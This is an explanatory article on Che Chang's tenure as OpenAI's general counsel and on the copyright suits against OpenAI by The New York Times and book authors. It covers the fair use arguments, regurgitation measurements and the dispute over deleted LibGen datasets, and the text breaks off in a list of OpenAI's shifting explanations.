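# Che Chang as OpenAI's general counsel: the copyright suits and Musk's case over the nonprofit mission

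## Who is Che Chang, and what has he said about AI and the law?

Che Chang became general counsel of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, in July 2023, just as the first copyright suits arrived. A general counsel is a company's chief lawyer, who advises its leaders, runs its legal department and oversees its lawsuits. OpenAI has since defended itself against The New York Times, groups of authors, and Elon Musk, the co-founder who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The latest dated source that gives Chang the title is a Bloomberg Law podcast of 2 December 2025, *OpenAI's GC Chang Shares Insights from 'Extremely Stressful' Job*. There is no known announcement of a successor, so he probably still held the post in December 2026.

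Large companies employ in-house lawyers and hire outside firms for particular matters. In a lawsuit, the outside lawyers usually sign the court papers and argue before the judge, while the in-house lawyers instruct them. Chang told Bloomberg Law that his team makes the strategic choices and answers for the result, but defers to the outside experts in many areas. Chang himself is less closely involved. Every day or two he skims an email folder that receives hundreds or thousands of litigation messages a day, and he asks his staff why a case is going the way it is. His section heads now pick most of the law firms. OpenAI's briefs are therefore good evidence of the company's position but rather weak evidence of Chang's personal views.

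Three legal terms recur in these cases. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Summary judgment is a judge's ruling without trial, given when no material fact is in genuine dispute and the law favours one side. Fair use is the US rule that some copying of protected works without permission is lawful. Courts apply it case by case, using four factors in the copyright statute.

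### Career

According to Northwestern Pritzker School of Law, Chang worked at a Silicon Valley start-up before studying law at the school, graduated in 2008, and then joined firms that served technology start-ups. One was Goodwin Procter, where he worked on technology transactions, according to Stanford Law School's 2023 speaker biography, *Che Chang*. He negotiated software licences and partnership agreements, and advised on new products and data privacy. Legal Dive, a trade publication for in-house lawyers, listed Reddit and Twilio among his clients. None of this was courtroom work, which is relevant to his later hires.

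He then spent about six years at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. He led the lawyers for its artificial intelligence and Marketplace businesses and, according to the later biography in Burton Awards' *Che Chang*, its storage business. He also set out Amazon's positions on AI legislation and met regulators in several countries, years before ChatGPT made such work common for company lawyers.

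Chang joined OpenAI in 2021 as its second lawyer, when the company had just over a hundred employees. He rose to deputy general counsel under Jason Kwon, who had become general counsel, also in 2021. Kwon had been an associate at Goodwin Procter at around the same time as Chang. Kwon was still general counsel when ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In 2023 he moved up to chief strategy officer, and Chang succeeded him. Bloomberg Law's *'Supercool': OpenAI's New Top Lawyer Preps to Face Novel Issues* (2023) dates the succession to July.

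### Building the department

By October 2025, Chang had roughly 90 lawyers in a company of about 3,000 people, he and his deputy told Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025). In his first year and a half, the team added a few commercial and product lawyers as needed. After ChatGPT came out, by his own account, the lawyers spent about a year mostly reacting to whatever had just happened.

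Privacy regulators acted first. In March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI took the service offline there. LaCasse reports in *What's next for potential global AI regulation, best practices* that the regulator alleged OpenAI did not check users' ages and had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on such a scale to train its model. (LaCasse dates the ban to 3 February, which looks like a mistake.) OpenAI promised to cooperate and to clarify its legal basis, and the European Data Protection Board set up a ChatGPT task force.

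Chang discussed the use of personal data in training at a privacy professionals' conference in Washington on 4 and 5 April 2023. As attendees paraphrased him in JD Supra, he argued that the format of personal data in a training set matters more than its content. A model may learn from it where a name belongs in a sentence or what an email address looks like, and it makes no difference who the person is. This is a reasonable point about what training requires, but it doesn't really answer the Garante's objection, because European data protection law governs the collection of personal data whatever the collector hopes to learn from it. The attendees still thought that the difference between what companies collect and what they need might suggest a way to reduce the risk.

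Authors and The New York Times then filed six copyright suits within roughly six months in 2023. OpenAI had no in-house litigator when the first was filed, and it hired Renny Hwang from Google that July. Hwang had relevant experience, having managed Google's defence against Oracle over the use of Java code in Android, which ended in a fair use victory at the Supreme Court. By July 2024 he was deputy general counsel and head of litigation, his title when he appeared on the podcast Law, disrupted (2024). In 2023 OpenAI also recruited Ben Rossen from the Federal Trade Commission, which was then investigating the company's data practices.

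Chang has said he tries to guess where trouble will come from in the next three to six months and hires for it in advance. When regulators began to look at OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, he looked for antitrust lawyers. When the company's unusual corporate structure drew attention, he added corporate lawyers. Sometimes he guessed wrong and had to rely on outside firms while he scrambled to catch up. He has mostly hired senior people because there is little time to train anyone, though he has also hired a couple of recent college graduates as contract analysts. In October 2024, OpenAI appointed Scott Schools, a former federal prosecutor who had done the equivalent job at Uber, as chief compliance officer, and Chang was quoted welcoming him (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI has since continued to recruit in new fields, and has sought a lawyer for its chip business (*Associate General Counsel, Commercial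 (Silicon)*).

Some of the lawyers work inside the product and research divisions, so they understand the technology and hear about launches in advance. Chang told Bloomberg Law that the technical teams listen because the lawyers are practical, and that "we'll put our foot down when we need to." He gave no example of a product the lawyers had stopped.

Latham & Watkins, Morrison & Foerster, and Keker, Van Nest & Peters handle most of the copyright defence. Hwang had been an associate at Latham and had worked with Keker on the Oracle case. He summed up his hiring rule as "We don't hire jackasses or jerks." Chang looks more for adaptability. Hardly anyone had applied copyright law to AI until recently, so he wants lawyers who can rethink a field they may already know thoroughly.

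### On lawyers' use of AI, and on copyright

Soon after his promotion, Chang told Legal Dive that his team was "navigating and shaping largely uncharted legal territory." In an interview that year at the Ai4 conference, published by Turing Post as *OpenAI GC Che Chang on Managing Risks and Rewards of AI*, he recalled testing GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and concluding that nobody would ever use it for legal work because "your lawyer can't be wrong two out of ten times." Other companies changed his mind by connecting the model to reliable databases and giving it the right context. His lawyers used ChatGPT to turn drafts into plainer English, and staff across the company used it to summarise meetings.

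Chang has reassured lawyers about AI. At a Northwestern conference on 1 February 2024, he compared it to legal databases, which saved lawyers trips to the library but left them responsible for understanding the issues, explaining them and deciding what to do. A year later, he told a room of securities lawyers that none of them would be much affected. His forecast covered established practitioners but not the junior lawyers who do most of the searching and summarising, for whom the comparison with databases is less comforting.

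Chang made his most specific early remarks on copyright at a Berkeley Law symposium in San Francisco on 8 June 2023, when he was still deputy general counsel. Eslinger (2023) reported in *OpenAI To Bar Users From Copying Living Artists, Atty Says* that Chang expected copyright in AI-generated works to depend, case by case, on how much control the person had exercised over the machine, with perhaps a "lighter degree of copyright" for some. He described training as large-scale statistics in which the system analyses existing text or images and learns to predict. He also said OpenAI would soon stop users from generating pictures in the style of living artists, "even though it's not legally necessary."

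Chang offered artists a concession on what users can make, and presented it as a courtesy. He conceded nothing on what the company can train on, and Eslinger noted that OpenAI hoped to keep using the artists' work for training. Chang took much the same line nine months later at South by Southwest (SXSW), the festival in Austin, where he spoke on 12 March 2024, according to SXSW's *Che Chang*, the festival's page on him. He described a tag that lets owners keep their images out of training, modelled on the file that websites use to turn away search engines. He also said that OpenAI was in the right on the law. The account of that talk, MoFo's *SXSW Retrospective*, comes from Morrison & Foerster, one of the firms defending OpenAI, so it is probably friendly to the company.

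The two remarks, that the territory is uncharted and that OpenAI is plainly in the right, are compatible if old rules cover the new facts and no court has yet confirmed it. That seems to be roughly the department's view. At Northwestern, Chang likened the AI disputes to Viacom's suit against YouTube and to the car's replacement of the horse and buggy, and Hwang argued on *Law, disrupted* that existing law is well equipped to deal with copyright and fair use in AI. But when Chang expressed confidence in 2024, he was a defendant's lawyer with the cases still open, and he gave no legal reasoning for it in public. For a longer statement outside court, readers have to turn to his colleague Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, whose 2024 conference keynote was published as Rubin (2025).

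### On regulation

Chang's public record on regulation is very small. Two talks make up most of it, and they point in somewhat different directions.

At SXSW, Chang said that governments should be involved in developing AI because industry shouldn't make decisions of such magnitude alone. He recalled that OpenAI had sought government funding early on and failed to get it. He also pointed out that OpenAI had asked for regulation, which technology companies don't usually do. According to MoFo, the results of such efforts included President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act.

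On 28 January 2025 Chang spoke near San Diego at the Securities Regulation Institute, a conference for securities lawyers. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had just alarmed investors with a model that performed comparably to American ones at far lower reported cost. Daily Journal's *DeepSeek poses key questions for China and US, says OpenAI GC* (2025) has the fullest account of the talk. Chang praised DeepSeek's engineering, predicted that American models would soon overtake it, and said OpenAI had brought forward its own releases. He thought the competition would push the United States towards looser rules, because "Other countries are not going to consider waiting for us." He was "pretty optimistic" about federal policy and cited President Trump's repeal of Biden-era guardrails. He said European officials had admitted they were struggling to reconcile their rights-based approach with the economic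 opportunity, while Britain and Japan were moving closer to the American approach.

In a March 2024 account, Biden's order was among the results of OpenAI's call for regulation. In another account ten months later, the removal of Biden's rules was grounds for optimism. Calling this a reversal would be too strong, because the first account is a friendly summary and the second reports a forecast, and a lawyer can favour some regulation while expecting less of it. Chang doesn't appear to have said which of the rules he would have kept.

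Chang's forecast has only partly held up. He allowed that California and New York might be stricter, but by September 2026 the pressure to regulate AI had spread well beyond those states. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) described bipartisan efforts to regulate AI as intensifying across the country.

He also joked in San Diego about the chance of DeepSeek facing copyright suits like OpenAI's, saying "good luck suing that, right?" The joke implies that litigation burdens American companies and may never reach a Chinese rival. Congress might care about that argument, but it would be of little direct use to OpenAI in court because none of the four fair use factors concerns foreign competition.

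The record is so thin partly because others at OpenAI are responsible for speaking on policy. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026) reports that Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, joined in January 2026 to lead global policy. OpenAI (2026) published its policy agenda that June under the heading of Global Affairs. The legal department has some role in policy too, since in February 2026 it was recruiting a lawyer for copyright legislation, according to OpenAI's *Associate General Counsel, Policy (Copyright)* (2026). Chang has appeared at a fireside chat that Stanford Law School advertised, with the law professor Nate Persily as moderator, but no transcript seems to be public.

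### Speed, responsibility and Sora 2

Chang's two interviews of late 2025 are more about how it feels to practise law at OpenAI than about the law itself. In October he said the aim was to leave "our grandkids" a world his generation could be proud of, not to build the strongest model. In a Bloomberg Law podcast released in December, he recalled reading a newspaper essay, a few months after ChatGPT's launch, in which Henry Kissinger and two co-authors presented ChatGPT as an intellectual revolution. He had to sit down, because until then he "thought I was just working at a company." He said the main source of stress was making dozens of decisions a week that only hindsight would prove right or wrong, not the litigation.

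His tone here is graver than it was at Berkeley in June 2023, when he told the audience there was "not really a chance of existential crisis." He had presumably read the Kissinger essay by then, so the difference may reflect the audience as much as any change of mind.

Chang also defends speed. He tries to teach his lawyers that they won't get everything "a hundred percent perfect" in an industry that he says changes every three months. The launch of Sora 2 in the autumn of 2025 shows what that can mean in practice. Sora 2 is an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos, much like TikTok's. At launch, copyright owners had to opt out if they did not want their characters in users' videos. Copyright law ordinarily requires anyone who wants to use a protected character to get permission first, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

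The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, objected at once, saying that OpenAI, not rightsholders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a switch to an opt-in system, which would leave characters out until their owners agreed. Several lawyers told Bloomberg Law they were struck that a company facing so many infringement suits hadn't started with opt-in. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara University, wrote that the launch, like others at OpenAI, came with "highly orchestrated gaslighting to maximize the media coverage."

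Chang laughed off the suggestion that the opt-out rule was a publicity stunt. He said the publicity was "not intentional in the slightest" and that if he had wanted a stunt, "I would not have done it this way." As with ChatGPT, he said, OpenAI had believed in the product without knowing how big it would be. He also insisted that the company had followed a "thoughtful, deliberative process" in which it consulted rightsholders before and after the release.

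There is little evidence about motive. Lee offered an interpretation, and Chang denied it, as any general counsel in his position would have. The claim that OpenAI consulted rightsholders beforehand is more interesting, because it could either help or hurt the company. If OpenAI did consult them, it very likely heard the same objection the studios made at launch and went ahead with opt-out anyway. The opt-out rule would then be a risk the company chose to take, and a quick retreat would fit Chang's own account of moving fast and accepting imperfection.

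It fits less well with what he had said at SXSW about the first Sora. OpenAI had shown that model to testers, artists and filmmakers before releasing it to the public, and Chang explained that the company previews new technology so that it doesn't take people by surprise. Sora 2 did surprise people, as earlier products had. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson after she objected, and in March 2025 people used its image generator to make large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Copyright protects characters but not animation styles, so OpenAI was more exposed legally over Sora 2 than over the Ghibli pictures. It is not publicly known whether Chang's lawyers argued for opt-in before the launch, and such advice normally stays confidential.

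## How has OpenAI defended its use of news articles and books?

Chang said in 2024 that OpenAI was in the right on copyright, but he gave no legal reasons. The company gave its fullest reasons on 4 September 2026, when its outside firms filed two briefs asking Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, for summary judgment. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) covers books, and its second memorandum of the same title (2026) covers news. For the books motion, OpenAI doesn't dispute that it trained models on at least some of the authors' works, but it argues that doing so was fair use.

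### The claims, and what is left of them

The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers, and more than a dozen authors sued OpenAI on 19 September 2023, according to Authors Guild (2026). The named plaintiffs now include John Grisham, Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen and George R. R. Martin. They allege that OpenAI downloaded their books from Library Genesis (LibGen), an online library of pirated books, and trained its models on them. They also say ChatGPT can now produce competing books.

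The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It alleges that OpenAI copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, which repeats or closely summarises them and draws readers away from its website. Four other news groups have similar suits: the Daily News and its sister papers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports. On 3 April 2025 the federal courts joined the news and book cases before Stein, who has since trimmed them in several rulings:

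- In April 2025 he let the main copyright claims go ahead, including those over copying more than three years before the suits, which OpenAI had tried to get dismissed. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) lists contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) among the other survivors. But Stein also held that a summary does not infringe if it shares only facts and ideas with the original.
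- In October 2025 he kept the authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their books, relying on two answers about Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). A day later he kept their claim over the downloads.
- In December 2025 he dismissed Ziff Davis's claims for unjust enrichment and for evading robots.txt, the file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away. He reasoned that the file does not control access, as the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025) explains. He put claims about newer models, such as GPT-5, on hold.
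- In August 2026 he dismissed the publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, along with their trademark dilution claims. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories against Microsoft.

OpenAI presents the August orders as proof that the suits lack merit, which somewhat overstates what the orders show. The publishers had already agreed to drop the contributory claims after the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The central claim, that OpenAI itself infringed by copying the works, has survived every challenge.

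The publishers also still have a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids intentionally removing copyright information, such as bylines, in ways that help infringement. OpenAI says its software lost some bylines incidentally while extracting readable text from web code. It has defeated similar claims in other cases. In November 2024 another New York judge dismissed a suit by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they had shown no concrete harm. In September 2026 programmers who had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over an AI coding assistant lost an appeal on a similar claim. Neither case decided whether training is fair use.

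### The two California rulings

Two federal judges in San Francisco decided that question for books in June 2025, two days apart. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use and called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes." He also held that Anthropic's use of pirated copies to build a permanent library was a separate use and was not fair. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Shake Download Claims in Books Copyright Suit* (2025) notes.

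In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, and he excused Meta's downloads because their purpose was training. But the authors offered hardly any evidence about the market for their books. Chhabria thought most developers would lose if plaintiffs brought better evidence, since AI models could flood the market with competing works. OpenAI can therefore cite both judges on training, though the authors suing it can cite Alsup on piracy and Chhabria on markets.

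According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the Times says neither ruling governs its case because the California plaintiffs did not show that AI outputs competed with their work, and because a New York court must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The second point is correct, though Stein may still find the California reasoning persuasive. The first helps the Times only if it has better evidence of such competition, which OpenAI denies.

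Appeals courts have given little guidance so far. In July 2026, Chhabria refused to allow the *Kadrey* authors an early appeal over the downloads, according to Copyhype (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the authors suing it cited any appeals court ruling on AI training in their September briefs.

### The purpose of the copying

The first fair use factor is the purpose of the use, especially whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose from the original's. OpenAI bases its argument on how training works. The model receives an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. Software compares this prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's numerical settings, repeating the process millions of times. OpenAI then tests the model on text it has never seen, and cites this as evidence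 that it wanted general patterns of language, not copies. On this argument, training has a different purpose from the books themselves, which were written for people to read.

OpenAI relies heavily on *Google Books*, a 2015 decision in which the Second Circuit let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that displayed short snippets. The authors reply that Google's tool could not write a rival book. Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that OpenAI meant its models to compete with the authors. As evidence, it cites Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. He tweeted that his "research mission" was to have GPT write the last two books of Martin's series, and he thought the displacement of authors was "acceptable economic disruption."

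The authors chose this evidence with *Kadrey* in mind. In that case, Chhabria saw no sign that Meta had designed its model to compete with the plaintiffs' books, but he wrote that such a purpose would favour the authors. However, Gogineni posted the tweet about his mission in 2025, after OpenAI had released every model at issue, and one employee's boasts don't establish what a company intended. A remark from May 2020, just before GPT-3's release, may hurt OpenAI more. According to the authors, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, acknowledged then that AI-written books could substitute for theirs. The public brief redacts most of the internal documents, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is.

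The authors also argue that OpenAI did not need their particular books. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, a copier has to justify its copying, and the authors say OpenAI's witnesses conceded that a general-purpose model could do without these works. OpenAI answers that it needed an enormous amount of text, so using any one book was as reasonable as using any other. No single book is necessary to a model trained on trillions of words, so nearly all unlicensed training would fail the authors' test. If courts accepted OpenAI's reasoning instead, almost no individual owner could object.

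The parties also dispute OpenAI's downloading of books. OpenAI says it took books from LibGen only to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and that the download and the training were a single use. The authors want the court to judge the download separately. They cite *Texaco*, a 1994 case in which the Second Circuit refused to excuse a company's photocopying of journal articles merely because the company did research. *Google Books* helps OpenAI less here, because Google got its books from libraries, while LibGen's copies were pirated. The argument about downloads is probably the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. Neither side separates the uses consistently, though. OpenAI wants the court to assess the downloads and training together but ChatGPT's answers separately, and the authors want the reverse.

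### The works, and how much ChatGPT repeats

The second fair use factor gives creative works more protection than factual ones. OpenAI accepts that the books contain creative expression but says it copied them for their underlying patterns. The authors answer that books are at the core of what copyright protects. For news, OpenAI stresses that nobody owns facts, and cites the sports results of 13 July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals. These examples are not typical of the 10.8 million works, and copyright does protect a reporter's wording. Neither side expects much from this factor, which the Second Circuit has said rarely matters.

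The third factor is the amount copied. OpenAI copied whole works, which the authors say counts against it. In their opposition brief, the news organisations accuse the technology companies of wanting to be free to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. OpenAI replies, again relying on *Google Books*, that what matters is how much the public gets to see. Both sides have therefore put much effort into measuring regurgitation, which is when a model outputs its training text word for word or nearly so.

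| Test | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats, OpenAI's expert | 14 instances in 20 million conversations (0.00007%) | 24 instances in 20 million (0.00012%) |
| Real chats, plaintiffs' experts | 31 instances in 108 million (0.00003%) | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Deliberate attempts, plaintiffs' experts | 5.3 million prompts; at most 1,899 continuous words | Over 250 million prompts; partial text from under 2.6% of works |

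The experts searched 20 million conversations that OpenAI had handed over in discovery and found 14 passages from the 212 books in the case, or about one for every 1.4 million conversations. Twelve of the passages ran to 32 words or fewer, and the longest was 122 words. OpenAI also says that over a billion people use its models each week. Even at that low rate, one conversation per person would produce about 700 instances a week from those 212 books alone.

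In the deliberate attempts, the authors' expert used the developer interface rather than ChatGPT, fed the models passages from the books and told them to continue word for word. This worked 0.53 per cent of the time. The longest result, at 1,899 words, was about 0.6 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI says no ordinary user would do this, which is surely right, but the experiment is better evidence of what the models have memorised than of what users see. OpenAI accepts that models memorise some passages, mostly ones that appear many times in the training data.

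OpenAI's expert on news also ran experiments, and found no regurgitation in over 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. When he tried to force it with more than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles, he recovered an average of 2.3 per cent of their content. The publishers' experts, using special settings and far more prompts, got text from under 2.6 per cent of articles, and recovered on average less than 4.4 per cent of each of those. With millions of works at stake, the number that yield text could still be a couple of hundred thousand.

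A low rate doesn't settle whether the training was lawful. The plaintiffs mainly object that OpenAI copied their works to train its models, which it did before any user typed a question. The real chats also reflect OpenAI's safeguards: it removes duplicate text before training, teaches models to refuse requests for copyrighted material, and filters their answers. Those measures count in its favour under *Google Books*, but they don't affect whether it was allowed to take books from LibGen or had to pay for a licence.

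### Harm to the market

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the work. The plaintiffs claim three kinds of harm, and the evidence for each is quite different.

The simplest kind of market harm is substitution, where people use the copy instead of buying the original. OpenAI's economist Gregory Leonard compared sales of over 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used in training, and found no statistically significant difference. Another OpenAI economist, Avi Goldfarb, found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' websites any less. OpenAI adds that the Times has more subscribers than ever, though this is weaker evidence because the paper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Over 95 per cent of the Times's works in the case also predate OpenAI's founding, and OpenAI doubts that anyone skips the current paper because a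 chatbot can provide old news.

OpenAI says the plaintiffs have no comparable sales or traffic studies. The suing authors say they don't need them because courts may infer harm by logic. They argue that each pirated download replaced a sale, and that the market would collapse if everyone did the same. OpenAI replies that it might have used library or second-hand copies, and that one lost sale per book is trivial. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers quote Microsoft's lawyer, who said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", whereas a search engine offers links. OpenAI argues that answering questions directly causes no legal harm if the answer contains only facts.

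The second kind of harm is lost licence fees, and OpenAI's own deals are evidence on this point. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it signed up the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, and that more than 20 publications, including The Atlantic and News Corp's titles, had joined by 2024. The authors suing OpenAI count more than 120 public licences across the AI industry and infer that OpenAI could have paid them too. They put the industry's spending on books at well over $1 billion, but that includes compensation for past use, so Anthropic's settlement alone could account for it. In January 2026 they also asked for the terms of OpenAI's deal with Disney, hoping to show that a licensing market is feasible, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

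OpenAI calls the argument about missing licence fees circular because a fair use needs no licence, so a missing fee can't prove that the use was unfair. It describes its news deals as partnerships that help publishers reach readers and build products. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, adds that licences bought to get access to content or settle a lawsuit don't establish a wider market for training rights. That seems right for many news deals, which may cover current articles and their display as well as training. But the book authors say that AI companies also buy licences specifically to train on books.

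Whether lost fees count probably depends on the first fair-use factor. In *Texaco*, the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees because a licensing system already existed. It later refused, in *Bill Graham Archives*, to count lost fees for a transformative use. If Stein finds the training transformative, the 120 licences may not matter much. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected claims for lost training fees.

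The third harm is "dilution", in which large numbers of AI-written books take sales from human authors without copying anyone's text. Chhabria reasoned that buying an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one is still substitution. OpenAI says copyright protects an author's expression but doesn't protect the author from competition. Alsup had taken the same view, comparing the authors' complaint to objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. The authors reply that schoolchildren can't produce endless books in minutes at almost no cost.

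As Chhabria recognised, no court seems to have decided a case on dilution, so Stein would be the first to do so if he accepted the theory. The evidence is also contested. The authors cite research in which AI-generated books reached the top of Kindle sales rankings and reduced sales of human-written ones. But in October 2026 the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this, and the court granted OpenAI's motion. OpenAI's page doesn't name the study, so the withdrawal may or may not affect the Kindle findings. The theory also fits famous novelists poorly. Chhabria doubted that AI-written books would take many sales from well-known authors, and unknown writers would seem to have more to fear.

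### The government and other outsiders

The Justice Department backed OpenAI on 1 September 2026. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) calls training extraordinarily transformative and Chhabria's dilution theory "deeply flawed." As a teenager, Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and the department argues that under Chhabria's theory she would have owed him damages whenever she published. It also warns that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies and old media, and would handicap American developers against rivals in countries that don't reliably respect US copyright. The department raises this last concern, which Chang had joked about in San Diego, mainly to explain the government's interest in the case.

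Stein doesn't have to follow the department, and the government hasn't been consistent. In May 2025 the Copyright Office appeared to endorse something close to the dilution theory, in a report that the department now asks the court to disregard. The department also addresses only training and insists that courts assess each use separately. That principle would help the authors if the court applied it to the LibGen downloads.

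On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supportive filings, including the government's. The others came from library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the investor Khosla Ventures and several law professors, including Ed Lee, who had harshly criticized the Sora 2 launch. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not mention any filing for the publishers. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, dismisses the national security case for free training as industry lobbying.

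The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It thinks training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. The distinction matters in the news cases because, since early 2023, ChatGPT has been able to search the web and answer from the pages it reads. OpenAI says this tool extracts facts, limits how many words it takes from any one source, and links to the pages. It also argues that publishers who knew how to block the tool and didn't had implicitly agreed to it, and that the Times waited nearly a year to block it.

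Wikimedia's distinction between training on articles and fetching them is sensible. Training combines each article with a vast body of other text, whereas a fetched page can supply most of an answer to a question about today's news. OpenAI's point about old articles doesn't help it defend fetching, so it could lose the claims over fetched pages even if it wins those over training.

Stein had not ruled on fair use by 2 November 2026, and OpenAI's list of developments in the case included no ruling late that month. Any parts of the case where he finds important facts in dispute could go to trial in 2027.

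## What did the disputes over evidence show about OpenAI's legal department?

While they argued about fair use, OpenAI and the plaintiffs also fought for more than two years over what evidence the company had to hand over. Part of that fight concerned OpenAI's in-house lawyers, who had helped decide to delete pirated books before anyone sued. Two judges criticised how OpenAI explained the deletion. There is much less public evidence about Chang himself.

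### Privilege, wilfulness and damages

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep communications confidential when they seek or provide legal advice. It covers communications with in-house lawyers as well as outside firms, but not the underlying facts. For example, a company can withhold an email in which its lawyer explains the risk of keeping a file, but it can't refuse to say whether it deleted the file merely because it told a lawyer.

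A client can lose, or "waive", the privilege by revealing the helpful part of a lawyer's advice and withholding the rest. It can also waive the privilege by relying on the advice in its defence, for instance by claiming it acted in good faith after consulting counsel. Judges sometimes impose waiver as a penalty on a party that keeps changing its claims. The privilege does not protect communications meant to further a crime or fraud.

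OpenAI's reasons for deleting the books could be evidence of wilful infringement, which means infringing knowingly or recklessly. If staff deleted the books because they thought the copies were illegal, a jury might infer that they knew this when they used them. That inference isn't very secure, because a company can discover a legal problem years later and then fix it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World points out that Judge Alsup faulted Anthropic for keeping its pirated library, so a developer seems to run a risk whether it keeps such books or deletes them.

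A finding of wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Copyright owners can claim these damages without proving actual loss. The minimum is normally $750 per work, but a court can award as little as $200 if the infringer proves it acted innocently. For the 212 books at issue, the ordinary maximum is $6.36 million and the wilful maximum is $31.8 million. The Authors Guild's summary judgment motion covers 194 works, which would lower the wilful maximum to $29.1 million. Any of these sums would be small for a company that, according to the same brief, is preparing to go public at a valuation of over $1 trillion.

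The authors also want to represent other copyright owners, and if Stein certifies a class, damages could cover every eligible book. A news report carried by ArcaMax put the deleted datasets at more than 100,000 books. For 100,000 books, the maximum would be $3 billion, or $15 billion if the infringement was wilful. Many books would probably not qualify, because statutory damages generally require prompt registration with the Copyright Office, and a jury could award far less than the maximum. Damaging internal messages could also be a "bigger bargaining chip" in settlement talks, law professor Yvette Joy Liebesman told Bloomberg Law for *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*.

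### The deleted books

An OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, and two other employees later downloaded more. The public version of the Authors Guild's brief redacts the date of the later downloads but places them after Microsoft's $1 billion investment in June 2019. OpenAI turned the books into two training datasets, which staff called LibGen1 and LibGen2. In the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI called them Books1 and Books2. The plaintiffs describe the name change as an attempt to hide the piracy.

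OpenAI deleted both datasets in mid-2022. Michael Trinh, an associate general counsel, testified on the company's behalf that the legal department had led the discussions. Another employee, Long Ouyang, testified that an in-house lawyer had sent him a message containing only an instruction to delete. He assumed the reason was copyright. In its objection to a later court order, OpenAI (2025) stresses that it had already stopped training models on the data and that nobody sued over books until a year later. The authors suing OpenAI reply, in Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection to Discovery Order* (2025), that these are the only training datasets OpenAI has ever deleted and that staff were still using them. The public version redacts their evidence of continued use. OpenAI eventually recovered versions of both datasets and handed them over, though the authors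 say they are incomplete.

OpenAI's explanations then shifted:

- In March 2024 its outside lawyers told the authors that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use." They repeated this to the court in April.
- In January 2025, when the authors questioned Trinh under oath, OpenAI's lawyer stopped him from giving the reasons because they were privileged.
- In May 2025 another lawyer for OpenAI told Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, that it was not claiming privilege over non-use as the cause. Wang ordered a second round of questioning.
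- In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew the two letters from 2024 and filed copies without the phrase about non-use.
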